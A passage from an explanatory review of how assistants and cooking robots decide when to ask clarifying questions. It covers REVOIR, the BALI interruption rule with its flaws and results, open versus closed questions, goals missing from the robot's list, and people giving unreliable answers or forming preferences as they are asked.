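REVOIR also allows for corrections. In the salad example, suppose the principal would say "strawberries, please" if the assistant brought tomatoes, and the mistake would waste one minute instead of ten. Acting immediately then wastes 0.2 minutes on average, so even a question that takes half a minute isn't worthwhile.

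In a simulated household test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer. Language models played the users, although REVOIR's internal model of the user was different from the one that played the user.

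REVOIR assumes it will act as soon as it has an answer, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose four dishes are equally likely, and the assistant shouldn't start unless it is at least 80% sure. A yes-or-no question that splits the dishes evenly raises its confidence only to 50%, which isn't enough to start, but two such questions can identify the dish. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise notes that a question may be worth asking because its answer makes later questions useful.

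### When a cooking robot should interrupt

The kitchen robot of Ghose and colleagues, which infers dishes from speech and actions, can also ask questions. Their method, called BALI, plans a few steps ahead to choose helpful actions. The robot asks a question when

H > C × log n

where n is the number of dishes on its list and C is the cost of interrupting. C is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row.

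Dividing both sides by log n shows that the robot interrupts when the entropy, as a fraction of its maximum, is greater than C. Suppose it gives oatmeal a probability of 0.9, and a parfait and a smoothie 0.05 each. The entropy is 36% of its maximum, so the robot interrupts if C is below 0.36, even though it is 90% sure. The rule treats a wrong guess that wastes 20 seconds the same as one that ruins a 20-minute dish, although asking could save at most two seconds on average in the first case and two minutes in the second.

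The result also depends on irrelevant entries in the list. If the list contains only two dishes and they are equally likely, the entropy is 100% of its maximum. Adding eight dishes with almost no probability reduces this to 30%, although the robot is just as unsure which of the original two the person wants. Ghose and colleagues included log n because resolving uncertainty is worth more when there are more plausible goals, but multiplying the cost by log n makes the robot less willing to ask.

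Once the robot decides to ask, it considers questions about preferences, ingredients and appliances. A language model scores how strongly each answer goes with each dish, and Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The robot picks the question with the largest expected fall in entropy. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that every answer is equally likely, which can make it choose the wrong question. The table shows how much of the entropy each question would remove in the oatmeal example, if the answers always matched the dish:

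| Question | Correct calculation | All answers treated as equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| "Warm or chilled?" (separates oatmeal from the others) | 82% | 12% |
| "Will you use the blender?" (separates the smoothie from the others) | 50% | 74% |

The robot would ask about the blender because it gives too much weight to the unlikely answer "yes", which would settle the matter completely.

The system also decides whether to interrupt without checking that a good question exists. If the list contains only "pasta with red sauce" and "pasta with tomato sauce", with equal probability, the entropy is at its maximum, but no answer could distinguish them. The system could avoid this interruption by comparing the penalty for interrupting with the expected fall in entropy.

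Despite these flaws, questions improved the results in 967 simulated cooking sessions. The table shows the share of steps at which the robot's best guess was correct and the number of mistakes it made per session. GOOD is the system that infers goals from dialogue alone.

| What the robot knows | Method | Correct goal | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of recipes | GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 |
| | Actions only | 49.8% | 11.8 |
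| | BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 |
| | BALI with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 |
| | BALI with questions and a larger language model | 78.9% | 3.1 |
| The 30 recipes | GOOD | 49.1% | 5.0 |
| | BALI without questions | 62.5% | 1.9 |
| | BALI with questions | 64.0% | 1.6 |
| The recipes and many ways to make each | BALI without questions | 68.4% | 0.1 |
| | BALI with questions | 95.0% | 0 |

Most of the reduction in mistakes came from combining speech, actions and planning, while questions mainly improved the robot's guesses about the dish. The robot asked roughly two questions per session when it had no list, and 1.2 when it knew the recipes and how people make them.

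Some of these results are hard to explain. Questions raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the robot had no list but by less than two when it had one, and the robot without a list ended up more accurate. Ghose and colleagues report that, with questions and no list, the last wrong guess came on average 6–7% of the way through a session. Since every later guess was right, accuracy should have been at least 93%, but it was 75–79%.

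Even in the sessions without a list, the simulated cooks chose from the same 30 recipes. Only three trials of the method have involved real people, all members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project. In one of them, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, and correctly inferred from the answer, "the bowl", that they were making a salad. It took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step.

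### Questions about goals that aren't on the list

A question that separates the listed goals may reveal nothing about an unlisted one. In the earlier example, a person takes out a large pan and sugar to make jam. If the robot has thought only of pasta and soup, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, "Do you need stock?" looks like an excellent question, with an expected information gain of almost one bit. The person says no, and the robot becomes certain of pasta. If jam had been on the list, the same answer would have given jam a probability of 0.71 and pasta 0.29.

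Asking "Sweet or savoury?" would have exposed the error, but the robot has no reason to ask. Pasta and soup are both savoury, so the question's expected information gain is zero.

Adding "something else" to the list only partly solves this. Suppose the robot gives "something else" a probability of 0.2 and assumes that half of the unlisted dishes are sweet and half need stock. The expected gain from asking "sweet or savoury?" rises to 0.27 bits, but the expected gain from asking about stock is 0.80 bits, so the robot still asks about stock first.

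Open questions avoid this restriction. If the robot asks "What are you making?", the person can say "jam" whether or not the robot has thought of it. However, a method that calculates a question's value from its current list will underestimate this benefit. REVOIR simulates answers only from users whose intents it has already proposed, so it can't anticipate an answer that reveals a new intent. It can still use such an answer, because the language model then proposes intents again.

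Closed questions are quick to answer, and the observer can calculate in advance what each answer would mean. Open questions take more effort to answer in detail, and a vague reply such as "something nice" hardly narrows the possible goals. In the OPEN study, some people whom GPT-4 interviewed with open-ended questions complained that it repeated itself or ignored parts of their answers.

A closed question can keep some of the benefit of an open one if it includes "or something else?" and the observer treats that answer as a reason to propose new goals. An observer could also ask an open question when none of the listed goals explains a person's words well, and a closed question when several do and need to be distinguished. None of the studies described here tests this way of choosing questions with people whose goals are missing from the list.

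One reason is that missing goals are hard to simulate. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) leaves unbounded information, question generation and replies in ordinary language out of its simulation to isolate language models' preferences about what to find out.

A related experiment suggests that we can't rely on models to choose informative tests by themselves. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents try to discover a hidden rule about coloured blocks, such as "an odd number of pieces", by proposing arrangements and learning whether each one follows the rule. Agents based on vision-language models proposed less informative arrangements than a program that generated them at random.

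### Wrong answers and new preferences

People sometimes misunderstand a question or describe their own preferences incorrectly. If the builder in Block Words gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the observer gains at most 0.53 bits of information from a yes-or-no question. The observer then needs at least 18 questions on average to become nearly certain which of 807 words is the goal.

Asking the same question again helps only if the errors are independent. If two goals are equally likely and answers are 90% reliable, one answer raises the probability of the goal it indicates to 0.9, and a second, independent answer that matches raises it to about 0.99. But someone who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, so the second answer may add almost nothing. Watching what they take out of the cupboard is a better check because it doesn't depend on how they understood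 the question.

People can also be wrong about their own preferences. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the features of articles by importance and found that the rankings predicted their choices poorly. Both results are reasons to ask about specific examples as well as general rules.

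A person may also have no preference until someone asks. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people construct preferences during a conversation instead of retrieving them from memory. Li and colleagues compared people who had been interviewed by a language model with people who had written descriptions, and found no sign that talking to the model had changed people's judgements. But writing a description can also shape a preference, and the comparison used group averages, in which changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

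If a cook has never thought about the sauce, a robot that asks "red or white?" may create the preference it then records. This does little harm if the cook would have been happy with either, but it matters more if the cook would have preferred pesto and picks red only because the robot didn't mention pesto.
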